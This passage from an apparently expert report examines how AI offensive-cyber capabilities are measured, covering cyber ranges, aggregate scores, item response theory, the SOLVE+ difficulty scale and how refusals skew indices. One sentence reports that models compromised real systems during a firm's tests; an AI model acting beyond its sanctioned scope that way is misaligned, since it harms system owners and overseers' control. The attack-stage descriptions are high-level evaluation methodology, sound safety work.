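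AISI plans to give the next version of the range two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. This will correct the mistake and also distinguish two kinds of failure that would look the same from a single starting point outside the network. If a model succeeds from the foothold but fails from outside, the difficulty lies in breaking in. If it fails from both, at least part of the difficulty lies in the later stages of the attack.

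### What a failure reveals

A full solve is strong evidence that a model can combine the skills an attack requires, because the agent must complete every necessary step. But it is evidence only for the skills used on the route the agent took. The Zero Energy results, for example, don't measure social engineering. A failure is harder to interpret, because one weak skill can stop an agent that is good at everything else.

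Imagine a range with three stages, and two agents with these chances of passing each stage once they reach it:

| Stage | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | 90% | 90% |
| Getting into it | 20% | 90% |
| Reaching the objective | 90% | 20% |
| **Full solve** | **16%** | **16%** |

The agents look identical if testers record only full solves, but if testers also record each completed stage, they can see that agent A gets past the second stage in 18% of attempts and agent B in 81%. Yet in ten attempts, agent A would reach the last stage only about twice, too few times for testers to learn that it is good at that stage. Testers can use records of progress to identify the first serious obstacle, but they learn little about later stages this way, so they need to start some runs at the last stage to learn about it.

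AISI measures progress on The Last Ones by counting completed steps and marking important milestones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes the ninth milestone as full takeover of the network. AISI plots the steps completed against the tokens spent, which helps to explain why an agent failed. An agent that is still advancing when its budget runs out may just need a larger budget, while one that stopped advancing long before more likely lacks a necessary skill.

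A step count gives every step equal weight, but some steps are much harder than others, so completing 22 of 32 steps does not mean doing 69% of the work. This kind of count also requires a planned sequence of steps, which Zero Energy and FrontierCyber do not have.

Irregular deals with this problem by hiding markers in the target system, such as unique file names and database entries. On one phone, for instance, it installed an application with a distinctive name that a web browser has no legitimate way to learn. If the name appears in the model's reasoning while it is attacking through the browser, the model has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the objective. Unlike the guiding questions in Cybench, the markers do not give the agent hints. But they reveal progress only where designers thought to place them, and a model that obtains the information without mentioning it may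 go undetected.

Experts therefore also read the records of runs and give separate credit for partial achievements, such as finding a promising target, discovering a real flaw or combining several steps without finishing the attack. An AI scoring agent helps, but Irregular checks its judgements against expert grades. These reviews reveal far more than a success rate, though they take more work and judgement than checking a flag.

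*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the number of machines the agent takes full control of. This works whatever route the agent takes, and software can check it. It suits an attacker who wants to spread as widely as possible, but it could mislead when the objective is narrow, as in Zero Energy. An agent that takes over many machines without reaching the right section might score higher than a more skilled agent that needs only a few to reach it.

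Active defenders will make failures even harder to interpret. Both AISI and Sperisen and colleagues want evaluations to include them, and for good reason, since most results so far come from networks without active defenders. But an agent that fails against a defender may have lacked a skill, attracted attention through carelessness or met a very good defender. Testers can narrow down the cause by running the same scenario without a defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* includes such a condition, and its attacking agent completed both scenarios in it. If the same agent then failed with a defender present, the cause would be the defender's actions or the agent's response to them, rather than an inability to carry out the attack.

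## What one overall score hides

When a suite has dozens of tasks, evaluators usually combine the results into one aggregate score, which is easy to quote and compare. But the score depends both on how good the model is at each kind of work and on how much of each kind the designers included, and a reader who sees only the total cannot separate the two.

### Where the weights come from

The simplest overall score is the share of all tasks that a model solves. Every task counts equally, so an area's weight is its share of the tasks. With two areas, the overall score is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, where s is the model's success rate in an area and w is that area's weight.

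Cryptography supplies 15 of Cybench's 40 puzzles and so makes up 37.5% of the overall score, while binary exploitation supplies two and makes up 5%. A model that went from solving neither binary exploitation puzzle to solving both would gain only five percentage points. These weights probably reflect which competition puzzles were suitable, since nobody has argued that cryptography is seven times as dangerous as binary exploitation.

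Weights can even decide which of two models comes first. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges. The last two rows of this table follow from the first two:

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 tasks) | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive (285 tasks) | 65.6% | 70.5% |
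| Average, each benchmark counting equally | 61.4% | 55.6% |
| Average, each task counting equally | 64.5% | 66.8% |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by six points on one average and trails it by two on the other. Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is too large to be due to chance, but GPT-5.5's much smaller lead on CTF-Archive could be, because each score there has a standard error of almost three points. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, while CTF-Archive counts only solved challenges, so the two benchmarks measure different things.

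An overall score depends on the mix of difficulty as much as on the mix of areas. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses 70 narrow tasks: 18 non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert. A model that solved every task at the two lowest levels and none above them would score 61%. Without the non-expert tasks, the same model would score 48%.

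### Correcting for difficulty

CAISI uses a statistical method that takes difficulty into account. Item response theory, originally developed for testing people, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In CAISI's version, AI models are the students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is:

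p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise that 50% to 91%. Evaluators can use this method to compare models that attempted different tasks, since a model gains no advantage from attempting easier ones.

However, the formula gives each model only one ability. If Mythos Preview has a higher θ than GPT-5.5, it should be more likely to solve every task, whether the task is a puzzle or a real browser flaw. The formula cannot represent a model that is stronger than another in one area but weaker in a second. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) says it chose this version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. It also states how it weighted the overall score, which is a matter of judgement.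 Each of the five domains, including cyber, counted equally, as did each benchmark within a domain.

Researchers have also questioned how well the method suits AI. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers than the human tests that the standard tools were developed for. CAISI's overall scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and its competitors were based on results from 35 models.

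The assumption of a single ability matters most when a model has taken few tests. In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, NIST reports an "overall cyber capability" estimated from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores also drew on tests in other areas. Kimi K3's score therefore has a wider margin of error. That margin accounts for the small number of tasks, but it cannot account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at something other than exploit development. A separate test, The Last Ones, gives the estimate some support. Kimi K3 also fell well short of the leading American models on that test, completing an average of 17 steps compared with their 28.5.

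### Gemini 2.0 Flash's uneven results

In 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 (22%) of the 50 challenges that Rodriguez and colleagues had chosen to match attackers' bottlenecks. Its success rate was 40% in operational security, 30% in malware development, 11% in information gathering and reconnaissance, and 6% in vulnerability exploitation. No area was close to the overall figure. Weighting the four areas equally would not change this, because the average of their percentages is also 22%.

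An earlier version of the paper gives the total as 12, with six easy challenges solved and no hard ones, instead of 11, with four easy and one hard. The total of 11 is more likely to be right. The earlier version's list of successes has nine entries, including a hard one, and the two basic checks of whether the model could follow instructions bring the total to 11. The percentages also support 11. If each challenge belongs to one area, they fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which add up to 11 of 50, and no combination gives 12 of 50.

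The area scores also do not establish that the model was six times as good at hiding as at exploiting flaws, because the challenges may have been easier in one area than in the other. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the model often made small mistakes in its commands, and that operational security tasks usually do not require a long sequence of perfectly written commands. The 40% score in operational security may therefore partly reflect shorter tasks.

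Six of the nine listed successes were evasion challenges, and all six were variations on two operations, differing in the detection software used or in how much information the model had about it. The model succeeded in 10% of attempts or fewer on four of the six. Each of those four counts as much towards the 40% as a challenge solved half the time. The overall result is lower when attempts are counted instead of challenges. The earlier version reports 209 successes in 1,270 attempts, or 16%.

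### Progress that misses one area

Gemini 2.0 Flash had done best at avoiding detection, but by September 2026 the pattern had reversed, at least on a different set of tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion in Irregular's Atomic Challenges and 100% in every other area.

Irregular also reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges (91%) at least once. Both unsolved challenges must be in evasion, because Astra never failed in the other two areas. There must also be at least five evasion challenges, since two complete failures out of four would hold the evasion average to 50% or less, and Astra's was higher. With the same success rate in each area, Astra's average over the whole suite would be 89% if there are exactly five evasion challenges and 76% if there are 11.

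Changes in the overall score can be just as misleading. With each area weighted equally, the overall score rose from 77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 84% for Astra. Nearly all of the gain came from the two areas where Sol was already strong, while the evasion score rose by one point. A defender who saw only the overall score might conclude that the newer model was harder to detect, which these results do not support.

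FrontierCyber, Irregular's benchmark of real products, has a similar problem with difficulty. The overall success rate rose from 15% for Sol to 38% for Astra. The gains differed greatly by level:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The largest improvement was on the easy challenges, and there was none on the hardest. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Irregular may have mispredicted the difficulty of some challenges, or the hard ones may have required skills that these models happen to have. Giving harder challenges more weight would therefore not necessarily make the total a better measure of ability.

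### A lead that came from cryptography

The American tests of o1 in 2024 show how one area can account for most of a model's lead. On Cybench, o1 solved 18 puzzles (45%), while the next best model solved 14 (35%). US AISI and UK AISI found that o1 solved every puzzle that any other model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography.

Outside cryptography, o1 solved 12 of the 25 puzzles. The runners-up must have solved 11 or 12 of them, because each missed only one of the 15 puzzles that o1 did not solve alone. Without the cryptography puzzles, o1's ten-point lead would have shrunk to one puzzle at most, so the lead is weak evidence that o1 was better at hacking in general.

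o1 solved a smaller share of the cryptography puzzles (6 of 15, or 40%) than of the rest (48%). Cryptography was still where o1 differed most from its competitors, but that finding depends on very few results. Of its three extra puzzles, o1 solved one on every attempt, another in three attempts out of ten, and the last only once.

In the British institute's half of the same exercise, a different model led on the non-expert tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the other models, solved 90% of them, and o1 solved 79%. Neither suite was large enough to establish which model was better overall, and because the suites had different mixes of tasks, there was no reason to expect the same ranking from both.

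### When a refusal looks like inability

A total can also confuse what a model is able to do with what it is willing to do. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, the plain average of two scores. One measures whether a model can find flaws in finished programs without seeing the source code. The other measures how far it gets through an attack on a company-style network, both with and without stolen login details. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested 18 models, including these five:

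| Model | Finding flaws | Attack progress | Furthest stage reached | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Objective | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Lateral movement | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Objective | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Lateral movement | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Objective | 37 |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 tie on the index, although Kimi K3 scored almost twice as high at finding flaws and Muse Spark got much further in the attacks. The attack score is also an aggregate. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on it than GLM-5.2, presumably because Sol made steadier progress across repeated runs, even though GLM-5.2 reached the final objective and Sol did not.

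In October, Booz Allen (2026) extended the index to 30 models and put an asterisk beside those that refused to carry out attacks without special authorisation from their developers. The firm notes that these models may still be able to do vulnerability research. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused attack requests where Booz Allen had no privileged account or the developer did not offer one.

If a refusal counts as no progress, a model that scored 60 at finding flaws but refused to attack would get 30 on the index, behind a model that attempted the attack and scored 35 on both halves. Readers who missed the asterisk would think the model that refused was weaker. They could also mistake a change in policy for a loss of skill. Grok-4.5 came second in September and reached the attack's objective, so Grok 4.7's refusal is not evidence that the newer model is less capable.

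Refusals also depend on the version of the model and on how testers present a task. Booz Allen reports that OpenAI's general model refused a task requiring stealth, while a version tuned for cyber work carried out the same task. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-development tasks, which testers did not present as malicious.

Refusals can distort a capability profile (results reported separately for each area) as well as an overall score, because models refuse more often in some areas than in others. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's narrow tasks, mostly in reverse engineering. If the institute had counted those refusals as failures, the model would have looked weaker, especially at reverse engineering. Evaluators could avoid this by reporting refusals separately from failed attempts.

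The half of the index that measures finding flaws combines an easy test, with a flaw planted in a small program, and a hard one, with a genuine flaw in a large software library. According to Booz Allen, models of every kind scored near the maximum on the planted flaw. That is hard to reconcile with the index, where eight of the 18 models have a score of zero for finding flaws. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that Booz Allen also contradicts itself on the genuine flaw, stating that all nine leading models it tested on that flaw scored zero and then that Anthropic's leading models identified it.

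Booz Allen (2026) announced the index in the same press release as Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous attacks, so the firm benefits commercially if readers find the threat alarming. This is a reason to want independent replication, especially of the flaw-finding scores. The commercial interest does not affect the arithmetic of the index, and the firm deserves credit for publishing both halves, because readers could not otherwise see what the average combines.

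### The case for a single score

Evaluators still have good reasons to publish totals. If a model that is good at one kind of work is usually good at the others, a single number loses less information than the examples above suggest. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared how 17 general benchmarks rank AI models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

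This has a plausible explanation in cyber work as well. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. Such improvements should help in many areas at once.

But Epoch AI's correlations come from subjects such as mathematics and coding, not from different areas of cyber work. They also depend partly on the range of models compared. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test, so including both raises the correlation, as Epoch AI warns. Benchmarks may agree much less on models released within a few months of each other, which are usually the ones evaluators need to compare. A related Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that a single general component captured about half the variation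 in benchmark scores.

Correlation also reflects how models rank, not how well they perform. If every model's success rate in evasion were exactly half its rate in exploitation, the models would rank identically in both areas. Evaluators could use exploitation scores to predict which model was best at evasion, but those scores would be double its actual success rate in evasion.

In UK AISI's comparison of freely downloadable models with the leading closed ones, the size of the gap depended on the type of test. GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek V4 Pro both on narrow tasks and on The Last Ones, a cyber range. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released about four months earlier, but on the range it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The institute treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

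Small samples are a second reason to report an overall score. If Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 6 of 15 challenges in operational security, the standard error of its 40% is about 13 percentage points, compared with about 6 for its overall score of 22% on 50 challenges. The gap between 40% in operational security and 6% in exploitation is still probably too large to be chance, but less clearly than the standard errors suggest, because most of the successes were variations on the same two operations. Smaller gaps between areas would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

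*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses this problem for AI evaluation in general. Estimates that use only one area's data are imprecise when that area has few graded results. The paper uses small area estimation, a family of methods from survey research in which a statistical model informs each area's estimate with data from other areas. This usually makes noisy estimates steadier, but it relies on the areas being related. It could make an exceptional area, as evasion may be for Astra, look more ordinary than it is.

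The strongest argument for a single score is that evaluators need one quantity, measured the same way for old and new models, to say how fast models are improving. AISI uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes human experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold per year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

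Separate trends for each area would be much harder to estimate. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, so dividing them among even four areas would leave one or two in each. The institute also had to limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit the newest models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a time horizon.

Other estimates suggest a similar pace. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a Lyptus Research study found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI cites work by METR, a research non-profit, that implies 4.2 months for software tasks. AISI's own February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

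This is good evidence that AI models' general ability to do such work is growing quickly, and an aggregate is the right tool for showing that. It does not show that every area is improving at the same rate. AISI's time horizons come from tasks in which models find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, and the institute notes that these tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. Evasion, which rose by one point between Sol and Astra, could stop improving for some time without affecting the trend in time horizons.

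## Scoring each area separately

Evaluators can most directly keep an area such as evasion visible by publishing a capability profile, with a score for each area, instead of a total. But success rates also depend on how hard each area's tests are. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, which could mean that the model is worse at evasion or just that Irregular's evasion tasks are harder. To distinguish between these explanations, evaluators need a measure of difficulty that works the same way in every area.

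Irregular's SOLVE+ is an attempt at such a measure, and it rates tests, not models. Irregular has a scenario's writers score it once, before any model attempts it. The score shows how hard the scenario is and which of the company's six capabilities make it hard. A scenario that scores 5.4 keeps that score however well models later do on it. Evaluators learn about a model only from its results, which they can compare with the difficulty scores.

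### The original SOLVE

SOLVE+ extends a difficulty scale that Irregular released in February 2025 for challenges in finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular wanted to say, for example, that a model consistently solves challenges at level 3, struggles at level 5 and cannot solve level 7, without first paying people to attempt every challenge. An assessor who knows the intended solution answers questions about four things: how hard the code is to analyse, how hard the flaws are to find, how hard they are to exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the work requires. Each receives a score from 0 to 10, and a formula combines the four scores into a total close to the highest.

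The score applies to a complete challenge, not to the flaw alone. A challenge built on the same flaw can be easy if the solver gets a hint or the source code, and much harder without either.

To check the scale, Irregular scored 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It compared the scores with three other indicators of difficulty using R², the share of the variation in one measure that is explained by a straight-line relationship with another. R² was 0.83 for the number of teams that solved each challenge, 0.79 for the difficulty labels chosen by the challenges' creators, and 0.72 for the time until the first team solved it. The number of teams and the solve times were on logarithmic scales. These two indicators had an R² of 0.88 with each other, which the company treats as the most that any predictor could be expected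 to reach.

These are good results for a scale that needs no competition. But the sample was only 16 challenges, selected by Irregular, and a few were clear outliers. The competition was also already over, so the exercise was not a prediction of how people would do on new challenges.

Such a scale is useful mainly because it lets evaluators see at which level models are improving. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored near zero on its hard tier until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. An average over all tiers would have risen too, but readers could not have told whether models were solving harder problems or just failing fewer easy ones.

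SOLVE covers challenges in which the solver can read the code and must find and exploit a flaw. Irregular explicitly excluded network attack simulations and malware development. Yet Irregular says in a description of its evaluation platform that it divides its whole cyber set, including evasion and network simulations, into five levels based on SOLVE intervals. SOLVE+ has criteria for some of the skills that SOLVE left out.

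### From sub-capabilities to a scenario score

Scoring a scenario with SOLVE+ takes five stages:

1. **Split the scenario into steps.** Irregular recommends that each step centre on one of four capabilities: reconnaissance, social engineering, vulnerability research or exploit development. Operational security may add difficulty on top. If one piece of evasion work matters to everything that follows, the authors can make it a step of its own.
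2. **Score the sub-capabilities.** For each one, a reference table describes in words what the numbers mean. Reconnaissance has three: how much ground the agent must search, how complex the findings are, and how hard they are to put to use. On the first of these, 0 means that the agent receives the target's details at the start, and 10 means that almost nothing is visible and the target actively resists reconnaissance.
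3. **Average them.** A weighted average, with weights fixed in advance, turns the sub-capability scores into one score from 0 to 10 for each capability in that step.
4. **Combine the capabilities** into a score for the step.
5. **Combine the steps** into a score for the scenario, and add planning.

The formula for the fourth stage is:

Step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

Here c₁ to cₙ are the step's capability scores, and n is five because planning enters only at the last stage. The constant e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of raising e to a power. A capability that the step does not require scores 0 and adds e⁰, or 1, to the sum. Subtracting n − 1 removes these additions, so a step that requires only one capability gets exactly that capability's score.

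The hardest capability largely determines the combined score because each point on the scale represents a roughly exponential increase in difficulty. One extra point multiplies a capability's contribution to the sum by about 2.7. In Irregular's example, a step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security has a combined score of 3.2. An ordinary average would give about 2.5, which is lower than the score for exploit development alone, even though having to stay hidden doesn't make the exploit easier to write. Two capabilities that both score 3.0 give 3.7 because they contribute equally.

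Irregular combines the steps in the same way:

SOLVE+ score = orch/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₘ − (m − 1))

In this formula, s₁ to sₘ are the step scores, m is the number of steps, and orch is the score from 0 to 10 for planning, orchestration and operational diversity. The scenario never scores lower than its hardest step, so adding trivial steps cannot make an operation look easier.

Planning gets a single score because it concerns how the steps fit together. Adding it at every step and again in the total would count the same difficulty repeatedly. Dividing the score by five limits its contribution to two points, which is Irregular's best current estimate from its own data. On that estimate, planning makes a long operation across many environments and tools nearly two points harder than its steps alone, but adds only a few tenths to a short chain of closely related tasks. Irregular also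 considered putting planning through the logarithmic formula with everything else.

Irregular interprets the scores by the kind of person who could solve the challenge:

| Score | Label | Who could solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–3.9 | Easy | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | An experienced researcher |
| 7.0–8.9 | Hard | An expert researcher |
| 9.0–10.0 | Expert | Someone with top research skills |

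These bands resemble the British institute's expert levels, but they describe a whole scenario as well as a single skill. The formula can produce scores above 10. Irregular suggests thinking of a scenario with such a score as work for a team of world-class experts, and knows of no existing evaluation that comes near that level.

### A ten-step espionage operation

Irregular's worked example is a public emulation from MITRE, the non-profit behind ATT&CK. The emulation reproduces the behaviour of APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and combines methods from several of its campaigns into ten steps. Irregular scored it as if it were a test for AI models, and published these figures in its discussion of the results:

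| Part of the scenario | Score | Main source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Step 7 | 3.0 | Core technical work |
| Step 8 | 3.4 | Core technical work |
| Step 9 | 0.8 | Staying hidden |
| Planning, for the whole scenario | 4.2 | Holding the operation together |
| **Whole scenario** | **5.4** | |

The scenario's total score of 5.4 puts it in the "medium" band, which corresponds to work for an experienced researcher. Its hardest steps, 7 and 8, are both in the easy band, so by Irregular's scale a newcomer could do any one of the ten steps. The scenario is rated medium only because someone has to complete all ten and keep the operation on course.

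Planning adds 0.84 (4.2 divided by five), which leaves about 4.6 for the ten steps combined, 1.2 points above the hardest step. Irregular says the hardest part sets the score and the rest move it slightly, which fits a pair of capabilities much better than a long list of steps. The total may therefore also depend on how finely an operation is divided into steps, which is a matter of judgement.

The profile also helps in interpreting failures and successes. An agent that stops at step 8, the hardest step, has probably hit a technical obstacle. Step 9 involves little technical difficulty, so an agent that completes step 8 and then stops has more likely lost track of the operation or been caught. Stealth adds almost nothing to the difficulty of steps 7 and 8, so completing them is little evidence that a model could hide from a competent defender, even though the scenario as a whole is "medium".

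In the early version for selected partners, Irregular warned that the single total score "may be misleading" and recommended using the individual capability scores instead. In the public version, Irregular describes the scenario score as coarse by design and reports the steps alongside it.

### Difficulty from human and model results

Cybench's first solve time requires no expert opinion, and it predicted the results of 2024 models well. Zhang and colleagues found that no unaided model solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes, while most attempts at the other tasks succeeded. The first solve times are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the benchmark has tasks at many levels of difficulty.

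The relationship was already weaker for o1. In the US AISI and UK AISI results, o1 solved its 75-minute puzzle on all ten attempts, but solved one that had taken nine minutes on only three of ten. None of the five models solved another that had taken 29 minutes.

Some of this scatter comes from how competitions work. Irregular points out that teams choose the order in which they attempt challenges, partly by point value, and that they work in different time zones. The recorded time can include hours in which a computer was running a long calculation. Competitions also attract teams of different strengths, so an hour in one is not equivalent to an hour in another. A privately written test has no first solve time unless someone holds a competition for it, which is expensive and reveals the test to its participants.

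A solve time is also a single number for the whole puzzle. Two puzzles may both take an hour, one because the code is hard to read and the other because the flaw is hard to exploit. SOLVE's component scores distinguish these cases, but solve times and AISI's time horizons do not.

A third option is to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark focused on defence, does this with a form of the item response theory that CAISI applies to its scores. Every agent attempted each of 250 tasks four times, and the method estimated that even the strongest agent would solve 66 of them less than half the time, though the 95% interval is wide, at 48 to 78 tasks.

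This method estimates difficulty for models, which is what evaluators ultimately care about. But it works only after many models have taken the test, and it gives little indication of whether a task that no agent has solved is just out of reach or impossible. It also doesn't show what makes a task hard. SOLVE+ has the opposite strengths, so evaluators can use it to check whether a new suite has demanding tests in every area before they pay to run it.

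*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) combines the two approaches, though not for cyber work. It rates how much each test item demands of several capabilities, on a scale from 0 to 5, then uses an agent's passes and failures to estimate its level of ability in each one. This produces a profile of the agent, whereas SOLVE+ does only the rating step and produces a profile of the test. Estimating an agent's abilities requires an assumption about how demands combine, such as whether great strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another. The paper describes this as its central modelling choice.

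### FrontierCyber's two rounds of scoring

SOLVE cannot be used to rate a challenge that requires finding a flaw nobody knows about, because the assessor has to know the flaw to judge how hard it is to find. Most FrontierCyber challenges are of this kind, so Irregular scores the difficulty of its challenges twice.

Assessors set the first score before any model runs, by predicting how hard each challenge will be. They consider features of the target that tend to affect the difficulty of an attack, including its programming language, how readable and exposed the code is, how closely security researchers have examined it, how often flaws have been found in it, and how strong its defences are. They also consider the agent's starting access and how many flaws it would probably have to combine. For a phone or similar device, they start with the most comparable software and adjust for the entry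 point, the objective and the device's settings. They rate each challenge easy, medium, hard or elite.

After the runs, Irregular calibrates the predictions against verified solutions, partial progress and the routes that models took. A solution shows assessors what the flaw was, which they did not know at the start, and lets them judge how hard it was to find and use. GPT-6 Astra did better on challenges in the hard band than on those in the medium band, which shows why this second round is necessary.

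Calibration works much less well for challenges that nobody solves. No model solved an elite challenge in the published results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so Irregular has no complete solutions from them to compare with its predictions for that band. Lowering a challenge's rating after a model solves it also risks circularity, because Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest difficulty it can reach. If assessors lowered the rating mainly because the model had succeeded, that success would reduce the model's measured capability. Irregular describes basing the new rating on the flaw and the route, which largely avoids this problem if the assessors would have given the same rating had a human found the solution.

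Because updates and newly published flaws also change a challenge's difficulty, Irregular ties its results to dated snapshots. Each snapshot records the challenges, the versions and settings of the target systems, the objectives, the agent's starting conditions, and the rules for checking and scoring. Some challenges use the latest version of a product, while others use an old one to test whether a model can exploit a publicly known flaw.

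GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much a score can move while the model stays the same. Irregular published results for Sol in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and again when it compared Sol with Astra:

| Test | Sol, first report | Sol, in the comparison with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) |
| CyScenarioBench | 28% | 27% |
| Atomic Challenges: network attack simulation | 98% | 94% |
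| Atomic Challenges: vulnerability research and exploitation | 91% | 85% |
| Atomic Challenges: evasion | 56% | 51% |

Astra solved 38% of the later FrontierCyber set, two and a half times Sol's rate on the same set. Astra's rate is four times Sol's first result, but that comparison overstates the improvement because Sol's first result came from an earlier set. Irregular does not explain in its reports why Sol's rate rose between the two sets. The later set may have contained easier challenges, and differences in agent software or newly published flaws could also have contributed.

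The mismatch in evasion scores is more surprising, because changes in real products should not affect self-contained tasks. Comparing Sol's first score with Irregular's later figure for Astra would make the newer model look four points worse at avoiding detection, but in the direct comparison it was one point better. Chance or a change in the test setup could explain a gap of this size, so evaluators should compare models within one round of testing even when the tasks are stable.

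### Weaknesses of difficulty scores

SOLVE+ depends on expert judgement at nearly every stage. The reference tables leave less room for disagreement, and Irregular requires a second person to review the scores before it launches a new scenario. But the company acknowledges that the scale is subjective, and it said of the original SOLVE that different experts may score the same challenge differently. Neither introduction reports how closely independent assessors agree. The introduction to SOLVE+ also doesn't include a check against human results like the one on the 16 competition challenges, so the evidence for the four newer capabilities is weaker than for the two that SOLVE already covered.

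A more basic limitation is that SOLVE+ measures difficulty for people. Irregular presented the original SOLVE as measuring a property of the challenge alone, but conceded that difficulty for humans and for models could diverge significantly. For SOLVE+, it explicitly chose human difficulty because difficulty for models is a less established concept. Some evidence suggests the two are related. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which studies coding benchmarks, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that difficulty estimated from models' results rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. But a relationship that holds on average can still fail badly in one area. If models find evasion much harder than people do, an evasion test and another test with the same SOLVE+ score could produce very different success rates, and the original question about Astra's 52% would remain unanswered.

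An advantage of scoring by human difficulty is that it helps in judging misuse. Irregular proposes reading a SOLVE+ score as an estimate of uplift, since a model that completes an expert-level step lets its user do something that would otherwise require an expert. The profile then shows which steps a particular attacker could not have managed alone. This reading assumes that the user can get the model to do the work and recognise when it has succeeded. It also leaves out savings of time and money, so a model that does days of easy but tedious work counts as providing no uplift.

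Separate scores can still hide differences within an area. For example, the single reconnaissance score does not distinguish work outside a network from work inside it. Irregular notes that a model's skill may be uneven even within one sub-capability. Using more sub-capabilities would show more of this unevenness, but would require more judgements for every step and leave fewer results for each skill.

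Irregular, the company that designed SOLVE+, sells evaluations. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes it as working closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, and Irregular's *Publications* lists joint work with developers whose models it tests, including an assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that used SOLVE. Irregular would benefit if its scale became the standard, and some of its clients have an interest in the results. This does not make the scores wrong, and the company has published the framework and a scoring sheet and asked for criticism. Outsiders can score the MITRE emulation themselves to check whether they also get 5.4.

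They cannot do the same for Irregular's private scenarios, where they depend on what the company chooses to disclose. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real systems during Irregular's tests, and that the company declined to say whether the same fault had affected other clients. An independent group with access to the private scenarios could rescore a sample of them without publishing their contents.

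## Areas that are rarely tested

Evaluators often know which areas nobody has tested, and some publish lists of them. US AISI and UK AISI each ended the cyber part of their 2024 report on o1 with such a list. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues described what they thought the whole field had neglected. In this table, a dash means the evaluators did not mention the area as a gap.

| Kind of work | UK AISI, 2024 | US AISI, 2024 | Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025 |
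|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | No tests | No tests | – |
| Malicious code | Two tasks | No tests | – |
| Critical infrastructure | No tests | – | – |
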